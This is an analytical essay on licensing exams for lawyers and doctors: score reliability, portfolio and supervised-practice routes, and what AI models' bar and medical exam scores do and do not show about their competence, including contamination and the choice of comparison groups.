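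Exam scores are also only weakly related to supervisors' ratings. In the studies that Lombardi et al. reviewed, Step 2 scores often correlated moderately with later written exams, with a correlation of 0.475 in one family medicine programme, for example. In national data on emergency medicine, the correlations between Step 2 scores and supervisors' ratings ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. A residency programme that relied on exam scores would learn something about its trainees' knowledge but almost nothing about how supervisors judge their work with patients. The survey results suggest that patients notice some of the same things as supervisors.

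## Licensing people by watching them work

On a written exam, candidates answer questions about what they would do for a client or patient. Licensing bodies can also watch candidates do the work, using methods that range from a writing exercise on an invented case to months of real work. The more realistic methods can test skills that written exams mostly leave out, such as interviewing. They also cost more, and their scores are less consistent, because each case takes longer and candidates complete fewer of them.

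### Four methods, from least to most realistic

Examiners could build any of four tests around Joan Pruett's bakery client, who lost a page of his contract and misread the dealer's message. One is a written performance task, in which Pruett would get a file with the contract, the message and a few court decisions, and write a memo of advice. Graders who have never met her would mark it against a rubric. She would not have to win anyone's trust or, usually, look for anything missing from the file.

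At each station, an actor plays a client, such as an angry owner who mentions a lost page only if the candidate asks. The actor or a watching examiner then fills in a checklist. Medical schools use circuits of these stations, a format that Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in Dundee in 1975. All candidates meet the same client, which makes their scores comparable. But candidates learn what the checklist rewards, and a rehearsed phrase of sympathy may earn the same mark as real attention. Actors also cannot fake many physical signs, such as a heart murmur.

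For a portfolio, Pruett would submit letters and memos that she wrote for real clients, and bar examiners would mark them. Candidates have different clients, so one portfolio may contain much harder cases than another. The examiners also cannot tell how much of a letter a supervisor or an AI system wrote.

Supervised practice is the most realistic method. An experienced lawyer sits in while Pruett tells the owner that he may be the one who owes money, and over several months sees whether she returns calls and meets deadlines. But only the supervisor sees all this. Some supervisors are generous, and many have hired the candidate and want to keep her. Doctors' supervisors watch them for years, yet their ratings of hospitalists did not predict whose patients were more likely to die.

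### Why exams use many short questions

Until the early 1960s, American doctors taking the national board exams had to examine a real patient while an examiner watched. Two examiners' marks for the same candidate correlated at only about 0.25, and the National Board of Medical Examiners dropped the bedside test in 1964.

Examiners' differing standards explain only part of this. A doctor who handles chest pain well may miss depression, so success with one patient is a poor guide to success with the next. Researchers call this case specificity, and it means that a realistic test needs many cases. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the number. If *r* is the reliability of one task, which is roughly the correlation between scores on two such tasks, then for *n* tasks:

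reliability = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose one task has a reliability of 0.15. The exam then needs 23 tasks to reach 0.8, the lowest reliability Kane accepts for a licensing exam, because *n* must be 0.8 × 0.85 ÷ (0.15 × 0.2), or 22.7.

| Number of tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.80 |
| 51 | 0.90 |

Short questions can produce a reliable score in less testing time. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) allows about 60 minutes for a performance task and 1.8 minutes for a multiple-choice question, so 23 performance tasks would take about 23 hours. A single multiple-choice question is a much worse measure than a performance task, but even if its reliability were only 0.03, about 130 questions would reach a reliability of 0.8 in under four hours.

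Differences between graders also make scores less reliable, but adding cases helps more than adding graders. Suppose that 15% of the variation in scores on one task comes from lasting differences in ability, 15% from differences between graders, and 70% from how well the case suits the candidate. Adding a second grader would raise the reliability of the average score from 0.15 to 0.16. Adding a second task with a different grader would raise it to 0.26.

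Supervised practice covers many tasks, but often only one person judges them. A generous supervisor inflates every rating, so the error doesn't average out. With the same invented figures, reliability could not exceed 0.5 no matter how many tasks the supervisor watched. That is close to the agreement psychologists find between two supervisors rating people in complex jobs.

A less reliable test can predict job performance better if it measures something closer to the job. A score's correlation with job performance equals the underlying ability's correlation with performance multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If 12 stations with a reliability of 0.68 measured abilities that correlate at 0.5 with performance, their scores would correlate with it at 0.41. Scores on a written exam with a reliability of 0.9, measuring abilities that correlate at 0.4, would correlate at 0.38.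 But a candidate who failed the stations could argue more convincingly than one who failed the written exam that she might have passed on another day, and a licensing board may have to answer that argument in court.

### The NextGen bar exam

The new bar exam combines both kinds of question. Its 120 separate multiple-choice questions carry 49% of the score, and three performance tasks carry 30%, up from 20% on the old exam. The other 21% comes from six sets of questions, each built around one client's situation, in which candidates draft documents or answer questions about advising the client. Three performance tasks alone would give very inconsistent scores, so much of the total score's reliability comes from the multiple-choice questions.

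NCBE ran a full rehearsal in January 2026 with 1,512 people who had taken the old exam the previous July. The reliability was 0.87, between Kane's minimum and the level he prefers, compared with 0.90 in the October 2024 trial. The standard error was about 11.5 points, more than the 10 points between the lowest and highest pass marks that NCBE recommends. A candidate whose true level was 620 would score below 610 on about one sitting in five.

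Two graders marked each written answer independently. Their scores on performance tasks were close enough to need no adjustment 95% of the time in 2024, but only 77% of the time in 2026. NCBE described agreement in the rehearsal as strong and consistent with the earlier trial, which is fair for the other question types but not for performance tasks. On four questions about counselling clients, agreement fell to between 47% and 56% because one grader was not following the rubric. Double grading caught the mistake, which is a good reason to pay for it. Teams of graders who met regularly to compare their marks agreed more often.

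The first real sitting was in July 2026. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) gives these results for the six states that used the new exam:

| State | Pass mark, July 2025 | Pass rate, July 2025 | Pass mark, July 2026 | Pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 58% | 616 | 63% |
| Maryland | 266 | 63% | 616 | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 79% | 610 | 77% |
| Idaho | 270 | 81% | 616 | 80% |
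| Oregon | 270 | 75% | 615 | 80% |
| Washington | 266 | 72% | 610 | 74% |

Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri give a fairer comparison than Oregon, Idaho and Washington, because Oregon lowered its pass mark when it changed exams, and Idaho and Washington had already lowered theirs by February 2026. By NCBE's conversion, the first three states' pass marks stayed the same, and their combined pass rate rose from 67% to 70%. In the five largest jurisdictions that kept both the old Uniform Bar Exam and their old pass marks, pass rates fell by three to five percentage points. The gains were largest among people retaking the exam. Their pass rate rose from 26% to 40% in Maryland and from 27% to 38% in Connecticut, but did not change in Missouri.

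The new exam may suit people who struggle to memorise law, or the conversion may have made the old standard slightly easier to reach. People in the January rehearsal scored lower on the new scale than the conversion predicted, which suggests the standard became harder to reach. But their results did not count, and they typically spent 37 minutes on a performance task meant to take 60. Pass rates also don't measure whether the exam selects better lawyers.

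States also learn less than they could from the new skills questions because, according to The Bar Examiner, there are no separate results for sections or question types.

### Actors as patients

From 2004 to 2020, American medical students had to take Step 2 Clinical Skills, the part of the licensing exam in which they met actors playing patients. A candidate travelled to one of five cities and saw 12 patients in a day, with up to 15 minutes for each and 10 more to write a note. The actors recorded which questions the candidate had asked and which examinations they had done, and rated their communication and spoken English. Doctors marked the notes.

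Critics objected mainly to the cost. In the exam's last years the fee was about $1,300 before travel, and about 95% of students at American medical schools passed at the first attempt. Together, students therefore paid about $26,000 in fees for each one who failed the first time, and most of those passed later. In 2013 Lehman and Guercio called the exam "a poor value proposition" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Candidates also got little more than a pass or a fail, so those who failed learned little about what to improve.

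The exam may have been useful despite its low failure rate, since students may have learned to interview patients partly because they knew they would be tested on it. Researchers connected with the exam also found that its scores modestly predicted supervisors' ratings of new doctors' communication, history-taking and physical examination, though those ratings are a weak measure of patient care. Better evidence comes from Canada, where doctors with low communication scores on a similar exam received more complaints from patients years later. The American exam was a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it was thin, and at 12 cases it was probably too short to judge borderline candidates well.

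Since the exam ended for good in January 2021, American medical schools have judged their own students' clinical skills. Doctors who trained abroad need to provide other evidence of their clinical skills, such as a licence or an attestation from their medical school, and pass an English test for healthcare workers.

Britain has moved towards a common standard by requiring students graduating from its medical schools since the 2024–25 academic year to pass the Medical Licensing Assessment. This combines a national computer-based test of 200 multiple-choice questions with a clinical exam, usually a circuit of stations, that each medical school runs for its own students under rules from the General Medical Council, the regulator. This arrangement spreads the cost of actors and examiners among the schools, but it means they judge people they have taught, and a borderline student might pass at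 one school and fail at another. The council runs its own stations for most doctors trained abroad.

### Portfolios and supervised practice for lawyers

Oregon's Supreme Court approved a way to license lawyers without a bar exam in November 2023, and the programme opened to graduates generally in May 2024. Candidates complete 675 hours of paid or unpaid legal work under a supervisor and submit at least eight pieces of legal writing. They also lead at least two client interviews or counselling sessions and two negotiations, and the supervisor scores each of these. Merritt and colleagues note that bar examiners assess the portfolios independently of the supervisor.

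Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* sets out a similar plan. Candidates would complete 825 hours of supervised practice, about six months' work, under a lawyer with at least three years' experience. In most cases, the lawyer would have to pay them. Bar examiners would mark two pieces of written advice to clients, two persuasive documents and two legal memos. The supervisor would score two client interviews, one negotiation, the candidate's fact research and how well the candidate manages a workload.

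A bar examiner who doesn't know the candidate marks the writing, which a conventional exam can also test. The interviews and negotiation are the main reason for having a portfolio, but only one person judges them, and that person has often hired the candidate. The state could have a second lawyer watch or listen to a recording, but clients would have to agree to it. Only 10 of the plan's 825 hours have to involve direct contact with clients.

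Washington's examiners would have six written pieces to judge. If each had a reliability of 0.15, the six together would have a reliability of only 0.51. Documents that take days to write may be better evidence than an hour's exam answer, but the states will need to measure that. The plan also requires candidates to pass every submission, so even a strong candidate has a fair chance of failing one, and it matters a lot whether candidates can replace a failed piece.

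Supporters of the plan also want to make the profession more diverse. In 2023, 84% of white candidates and 58% of Black candidates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, according to American Bar Association figures cited in Washington State Bar News. Sceptics answer that supervisors may be biased too. Portfolio candidates would also have no bar exam score to transfer to another state. The proposal went to the state's Supreme Court in April 2026, and Washington State Bar News' *News, Information, and Resources of Interest to WSBA Members* (2026) reported in July that the court had not yet decided.

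From February 2027, according to UC Law SF, candidates in Nevada will take a multiple-choice test of basic law, which they can sit from the middle of law school, and a performance test soon after graduation. They must also complete 60 hours of supervised practice, or about a week and a half of full-time work. UC Law SF compares this requirement to a medical residency, which lasts at least three years. Sixty hours is enough time to meet some clients, but not for a supervisor to learn much about how someone handles a workload.

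### How well people licensed this way perform

The best-known evidence comes from New Hampshire. Since 2005, students in the Daniel Webster Scholar Honors Program have spent their last two years of law school on practical courses, with simulated clients and portfolios that bar examiners review. Graduates join the state's bar without taking the usual two-day exam. *Ahead of the Curve* (Gerkman and Harman, 2015), quoted in Washington State Bar News, compared the programme's students with lawyers admitted within the previous two years. Both groups interviewed actors playing clients, and the students did better. Neither law school admission test scores nor class rank predicted who did well.

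That result makes it less likely that the programme simply picked the cleverest students, but it may still have picked people who were already keen on client work and good at it. The programme also has students practise interviewing actors, so they had rehearsed the test. Gerkman and Harman's comparison is good evidence that practical teaching improves interviewing, but it doesn't show whether these graduates give better advice or face fewer complaints than other lawyers.

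During the pandemic, California created a temporary licence that let graduates practise law under supervision. It later let some people who had narrowly failed the bar exam under the old pass mark qualify fully after 300 hours of supervised practice. Merritt and colleagues analysed data from more than 4,000 graduates and lawyers connected with these programmes. Candidates found supervisors easily, and women and people of colour were more likely than white men to use the programmes. Merritt and her co-authors conclude that supervised practice lets states assess more skills than a two-day exam can. They acknowledge that they have no data on reliability, and their main findings do not compare these lawyers' later work with that of lawyers who passed the exam.

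California could make that comparison with its disciplinary records. The later careers of people who had narrowly failed would be the best evidence about the old pass mark. The comparison will take time, because the state's lawyers have seldom faced public discipline in their first ten years.

Washington may have created another opportunity by accident. In July 2026, the network at its main exam site failed and 647 people could not take the new bar exam, according to NCBE. The state's Supreme Court offered admission without an exam to those who qualified. Others could take a make-up exam, wait until February 2027 or withdraw. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that 171 people took the make-up exam.

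The state bar association will let lawyers admitted by waiver take the exam in 2027 so that they have a score to use in other states (WSBA, 2026). Some will probably fail and still be licensed, a situation that researchers studying licensing exams almost never get to observe. The volunteers will mostly be people hoping to move, and they will have been out of law school for a year, so their scores will not be typical. Researchers could still compare the work of those who pass with the work of those who fail.

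## What an AI system's exam score measures

Unlike the graduates whom Washington admitted by waiver, without exam scores, AI systems have scores but no licences, and no years of practice for researchers to study. How much their scores show depends partly on who gave the exam, how they marked it and which human candidates they used for comparison. The best-known case is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam in 2023. GPT-4 is long out of date, but other researchers have checked its result more closely than most, and newer systems' scores raise the same problems.

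### How GPT-4 scored 297

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of the model on all three parts of the exam. Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, a legal AI company.

For the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, the researchers used a 200-question practice exam that the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) had assembled from past questions. They gave GPT-4 one question at a time and averaged the results of repeated runs. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with 68% for students on NCBE's practice platform. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%). Its scaled score was 157 out of 200.

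Katz and his co-authors tested GPT-4 on the essays and performance tasks from the July 2022 bar exam. They found that it gave more detailed answers when it received one sub-question at a time, so they split up the questions and lightly reworded some of the essay prompts. Two of them, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on a mark for each essay by comparing it with real candidates' answers that a state had published as good examples. They marked the performance tasks in a similar way. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both, which they converted to 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tasks.

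Those points come from converting a mark of 4.2 out of 6 directly to 70% of the 120 and 80 points available. A state would have scaled the marks to match its candidates' multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 would earn more points in a year when other candidates wrote badly.

GPT-4's total of 297 was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, and this is hard to dispute. At a pass mark of 270, GPT-4 needed 113 points from the written half and got 140. By the researchers' conversion, an average mark of 3.4 on the written answers would have been enough.

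*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went much further and said the result proved that an AI program could do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers has much weaker support than the claim that it passed. NCBE does not publish the distribution of Uniform Bar Exam scores, and OpenAI cited no source for the figure. Katz and his co-authors wrote in a footnote to their draft paper that the score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

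In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) objects to comparing GPT-4 with people who took a February exam, when repeaters are more common. He reports that 426 of the 710 people who took the February 2021 exam in Illinois were repeaters. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups. The table shows the approximate percentile of its score in each.

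| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average from NCBE's data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. The figure for passers follows from that. About 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and 31% scored below 270 and so failed. The other 31% passed with lower scores than GPT-4, and they make up 45% of the 69% who passed. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

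The 15th percentile for written work is the least reliable of these figures. To get it, Martínez left out everyone whose written score was below 135, but some of those people passed because their multiple-choice scores were high enough. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.75 (an assumed figure), GPT-4 would be at about the 19th percentile of those who passed, still below about four out of five of them.

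Martínez also questions GPT-4's 140 points for written work. The two markers had no official rubric and no training as bar exam graders, and they knew they were marking an AI system's answers. Nobody knows what marks the published good answers had received. But Katz and his co-authors had other lawyers mark some answers without knowing who wrote them, and those marks were as high or higher. If its true score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half, but it would still pass the exam.

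Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates who took the exam before the pandemic set back students' learning. This does not answer the main objection, that the February group consisted largely of people who had already failed the exam. The July chart that Martínez used also dates from before the pandemic, and it puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile.

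Percentiles are also a weak measure of an AI system because they change when the human candidates do. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the national average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. Assuming the spread of scores that Martínez's figures imply, that drop alone would raise a score of 157 from about the 80th percentile to the 82nd. A licensing exam is also a poor way to rank people well above the pass mark, since candidates gain little by scoring far beyond it.

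GPT-4's score on the bar exam depends on the wording of its instructions. Martínez ran the multiple-choice part 50 times with instructions like the original ones and got 75.6%, almost exactly the published result. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when the instructions included sample questions with explained answers. Among people who passed, those two scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Human candidates all get the same instructions, but an AI system's reported score depends on which instructions the people reporting it chose.

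### Questions the system has already seen

An exam score measures a candidate's knowledge only if the candidate has not seen the answers. An AI system's training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Exam questions and model answers are often public, so a system may reproduce an answer it has effectively memorised.

The most direct way to check whether a model saw the exam questions in training is to search its training data for them, which usually only the developer can do. OpenAI did this for Katz and his co-authors and reported that their questions were not in GPT-4's training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the check. Searching for matching text can also miss a question that someone has paraphrased or discussed online.

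A safer method is to write new questions. Thai bar examiners wrote three essay questions and the official answers for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI system that includes GPT-4.) They did this before anyone sat the test, so no model could have seen the questions or answers in training. New questions prevent contamination, but a model can still be familiar with the style of the exam, which human candidates also learn from past papers.

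A system that can search the web may find the answers during the test. In *Beyond the Pass Mark*, a study from the first year of these tests that used the Japanese medical licensing exam, researchers had to drop 14 of 295 questions because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had cited a website that posted the answers. The researchers could detect this only because Bing listed its sources.

Even without contamination, a model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about the subject. Andreas Oranje, who runs NCBE's assessment programmes, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, because he thought anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world should be able to answer every bar exam question (Oranje, 2023). He attributed the shortfall to training text that includes the work of many people who are not experts and get the law wrong. Martínez also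 describes the bar exam as closed-book for people but effectively open-book for GPT-4. Reading widely is a legitimate way to learn, but a high score may show mainly that the subject is well covered in public text.

### Changing familiar questions

Researchers can test for memorised answers by altering questions that a model answers well. The simplest change is to shuffle the options, so that a model that has only learned "the answer is C" will fail. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, all five models tested still averaged above 80% on shuffled questions. But a model that remembers the wording of the right answer, rather than its letter, would also pass.

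In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". In one question, this replaced the option to reassure the patient. To answer correctly, a model had to rule out every other option. A clinician checked the altered questions, and 68 went into the test.

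All six models did worse. The two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, fell least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns, and that a system whose accuracy drops from about 80% to 42% would be unreliable in a clinic.

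The drop probably overstates the problem, because the altered questions are harder for anyone. Recognising one good option is easier than rejecting three bad ones, and when the best treatment is missing, the second best can look acceptable. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to doctors, so nobody knows how much a human score would have fallen. The sample is also small, so the true drop for DeepSeek-R1 could be between about 3 and 19 points.

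Still, the models differed greatly on the same questions. Llama scored 12 points below DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions and 41 points below it on the changed ones, so the original scores understated the difference between them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current systems may well lose fewer points, since the reasoning models lost the fewest.

The options can also give away the answer without any memorising. ChatGPT, for example, picked the right answers to social work questions when it was shown only the options. The Bedi test removes that clue too, because it takes away the option that looked right, so it cannot show whether a model had memorised the question or was reading cues in the options.

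### An exam with less public text

If wide coverage in training text explains much of AI systems' success in law and medicine, they should do worse in a profession that publishes less. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested them in one such profession, running nuclear reactors, where many of the documents are proprietary or hard to find online. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run American reactors, and until 2021 its written exam included a 50-question paper on the physics and equipment that all reactors share. Candidates needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

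The researchers used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model small enough to run on one workstation. Power companies often can't send plant documents to an outside AI provider, so a model they can run themselves is a realistic choice. On 14 exam papers from 2015 to 2021, Gemma answered 51.94% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and passed none of the papers.

A similar-sized model from the previous generation did much better in medicine. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on the exam that decides who gets specialist training places in Spain. Its score on the 2023 exam would have ranked it about 1,628th among the human candidates, high enough to choose from 43 of the 45 specialties.

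This comparison is consistent with the explanation about public text but doesn't prove it. The reactor exam also covers basic physics and thermodynamics, and the NRC's question banks were public. About a fifth of the questions depended on a diagram. The researchers also marked a response wrong if their program could not find an answer letter in it, which may have lowered the first score.

They then tried two ways of adapting the model. One was retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages, here from government handbooks on reactor fundamentals, and adds them to the question. The other was fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, here 3,577 questions from the NRC's banks with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model.

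| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 0 |
| With handbook passages | 62.3% or 64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages (best version) | 79.8% | 8 |

The two figures for handbook passages come from different ways of dividing up the text. Practising on past questions raised the score by nearly 24 points, about twice as much as access to the textbooks did. Some of that gain will be knowledge of reactors, since the explanations drew on the handbooks, and some will be familiarity with how the NRC writes questions, but the exam score can't be used to tell how much comes from each.

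Hwang and colleagues removed from the training set every question whose text matched one on the 14 papers. This mattered because the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper unchanged from its banks. But it wrote another five by modifying bank questions, and the originals of those could have stayed in the training set. Five questions per paper cannot explain a gain of 28 points, but they could decide whether the model passes a paper. Eight passes out of 14 is also about what chance would give a model whose true level is at the pass mark. Passing any one paper would therefore have shown very little. Reactor operators must also pass a test on their own plant and an operating test.

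### Scores in 2026

By 2026 leading systems were doing much better on bar and medical exams than GPT-4 had in 2023. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed 13 to 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions, scoring 88.5% to 93.5%. At its 2023 score of 75.7%, GPT-4 would have missed about 49. Descrybe had little reason to overstate the three systems' scores, because it sells a competing legal product, which it says got all 200 right.

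Medical scores are higher still. On 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant. In 2023, Bing scored 78% and ChatGPT 38% on questions from the same exam.

Multiple-choice exams can still separate weaker systems from strong ones. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), all five leading commercial models passed the 2022 Korean medical licensing exam, but only one of nine models built for medicine did. In the Spanish study, three larger open models earned between 64.7 and 67.7 marks per 100 questions after deductions for wrong answers, while the smallest model earned 49.4. Results like these can be useful to a hospital that wants to run its own model.

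*TW-LegalBench* (2026) found far larger gaps between models on the open-ended questions of Taiwan's legal exams than on the multiple-choice questions. Five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam. In Poland, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model took the 2025 exam for a tribunal that decides disputes over public contracts. They did well on the knowledge test, but the examining committee failed all three on the written judgment, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025).

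These written results depend heavily on the marker. AI models marked the Taiwanese answers, and Karp and colleagues found that AI markers often disagreed with the official committee. Human examiners also disagree. In the Thai study, three examiners marked a group of answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two gave them 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 AI models that marked the same answers, 22 gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Using AI markers can therefore make a written score look more certain than it is.

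The Thai study was stricter in another way, because the examiners did not know that AI systems had written some of the answers. Eight models, ranging from leading commercial systems to open ones, averaged 13.12 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. That average was within the range scored by the 42 law students who took the same test. But three questions are too few to rank individual models reliably.

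Exam-style tests are least useful for choosing between the best systems. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services and has built its own model, compared ten models on several legal tests (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The models scored between 76.8% and 84.3% on LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, and between 55.5% and 86.9% on a benchmark of longer legal work from the legal AI company Harvey. The model with the highest LegalBench score had the lowest score on the longer work, where the model with the lowest LegalBench score got 83.1%.

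## Why a pass means something different for a machine

Whether a good exam score should go with good work depends on how the two are connected. Psychologists studied this connection in people for decades before anyone gave an exam to an AI system.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished two ways in which a test can predict job performance. It can be a sign of an underlying quality that should help in the job, as when a mechanic takes an intelligence test. It can also be a sample of the behaviour the job requires, as when the mechanic repairs a gearbox. Wernimont and Campbell thought psychologists relied too much on signs.

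*Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) reviews the research that followed. In one study, maintenance mechanics at a food company repaired a gearbox, installed a motor and did two similar tasks. Their results had a statistically significant correlation with their supervisors' ratings, but their written test scores did not. Three other work samples, for sewing machine operators, closely copied parts of shirt-making, but their correlations with the operators' earnings were all close to zero.

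A test that samples the work itself can predict well even when nobody knows which qualities it measures. In *Admission testing for higher education*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018) studied applicants to a Dutch psychology course, who read two chapters of a first-year textbook and took an exam on them. The results predicted later grades about as well as school grades did. The researchers expected the exam results to reflect general cognitive ability, but found no relationship.

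Most licensing exams are mainly signs of competence rather than samples of the work. A bar exam's performance tasks come closer to samples, but multiple-choice questions sample only the ability to answer such questions. This has not been a serious problem with human candidates. In the 2022 estimates by Sackett and his co-authors, job knowledge tests predicted performance slightly better than work samples did. Samples matter more when the candidate is a machine, because they depend less on assumptions about what else the candidate can do.

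### What comes with a score in people

Joan Pruett scored 268 on the bar exam. She had finished law school, where teachers marked her work for years, and had studied for weeks before the exam, which takes some discipline. Her education and discipline will help her with clients whether or not they raised her score.

Some evidence on lawyers and doctors suggests that advantages like these explain part of the link between exam results and performance at work. Law school records may explain much of the link among Connecticut lawyers, and better training places may explain some of it among doctors.

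An AI system can get the same score without any of this, and that could weaken the link a great deal. Suppose that, among people, the knowledge an exam tests has a direct effect of 0.2 on job performance, and that diligence and experience together have an effect of 0.5. (Both figures are invented, with everything measured in standard deviations.) If knowledge and the other qualities correlate at 0.5, the correlation between knowledge and performance is:

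0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

Among candidates whose knowledge was unrelated to their other qualities, the correlation would fall to about 0.2, even though the exam and the importance of knowledge to the job would be unchanged.

Smith describes a 1984 review that found an average correlation of 0.78 between job knowledge tests and performance on work samples. The reviewers added that such tests can be used to predict performance only among people already trained for the job. The correlation therefore applies to trained people, who had usually learned the answers and the work together.

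Researchers in medicine have made the same point about AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) imagines a medical practice that has shortlisted a junior doctor called "Dr. A.I." with excellent licensing scores, and warns against assuming that abilities and traits defined for people also describe AI systems. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) sees no good reason to assume that licensing exams serve the same purpose for language models as for people.

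Part of the link between exam scores and job performance may still hold for a machine. Doctors who scored high on the internal medicine certification exam lost fewer patients, on average, than low-scoring colleagues in the same hospital. If their knowledge made the difference, a machine with the same knowledge should have some of the same advantage. Nobody has measured how much of the link in people comes from knowledge and how much from other traits that go with it.

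AI systems' exam scores may also correlate with other useful abilities, but for different reasons than people's scores do. Models trained on more data with more computing power are usually better at many things, so a model that does well on exams could also be better at legal work. Researchers can check this by giving the same models both an exam and tasks closer to the job.

### Exams and cases in LegalScope

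*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI models, sometimes counting different settings of one model separately, on 861 questions from legal exams and training materials in the United States, China, Britain and Australia. The models also answered 276 prompts based on 56 real Chinese judgments. Each prompt summarised the facts and one disputed issue, and told the model to write two paragraphs supporting or opposing the court's decision. The model had to choose the relevant law itself and could not search for it. An AI marker scored whether the law cited fitted the issue, whether the answer kept to the facts and the assigned side, and whether the conclusion followed.

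The models' exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.817. By the formula used earlier for lawyers, the exam would put two models in the right order about 80% of the time, and it did so for 78% of pairs in the published scores. The correlations found for people are much weaker, at roughly 0.14 between doctors' exam scores and their patients' deaths and an observed 0.31 between job knowledge tests and job performance.

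One reason for the difference is that the models varied so much. The weakest, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 45.6 out of 100 on the exam questions and 31.6 on the cases, while the strongest, GPT-5.5 High, scored 88.0 and 92.8. Licensed doctors have all passed the same exams, but this group of models had not been screened to remove the weak ones. The table shows how much the correlation between exam and case scores depends on which models are compared. Han and colleagues report the first correlation, and the others are calculated from their published scores, leaving out ties.

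| Models and marking | Correlation between exam and case scores | Pairs of models in the same order on both |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 models, AI marker | 0.82 | 78% |
| Without LLaMA 3.1 8B, AI marker | 0.72 | 77% |
| The 14 best on the exam, AI marker | 0.25 | 61% |
| All 28 models, human markers | 0.70 | 76% |

A buyer usually chooses among the better systems, where the exam scores were only a little more useful than a coin toss. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent. Even for all 28 models, the interval is wide, from 0.56 to 0.93.

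The results also suggest that exam scores predicted performance on the cases mainly because they reflected a model's general ability. All the cases were Chinese, yet scores on the American questions predicted performance slightly better (0.820) than scores on the Chinese questions did (0.788). If the exam had been measuring knowledge of the law needed for the cases, the Chinese questions should have predicted performance better.

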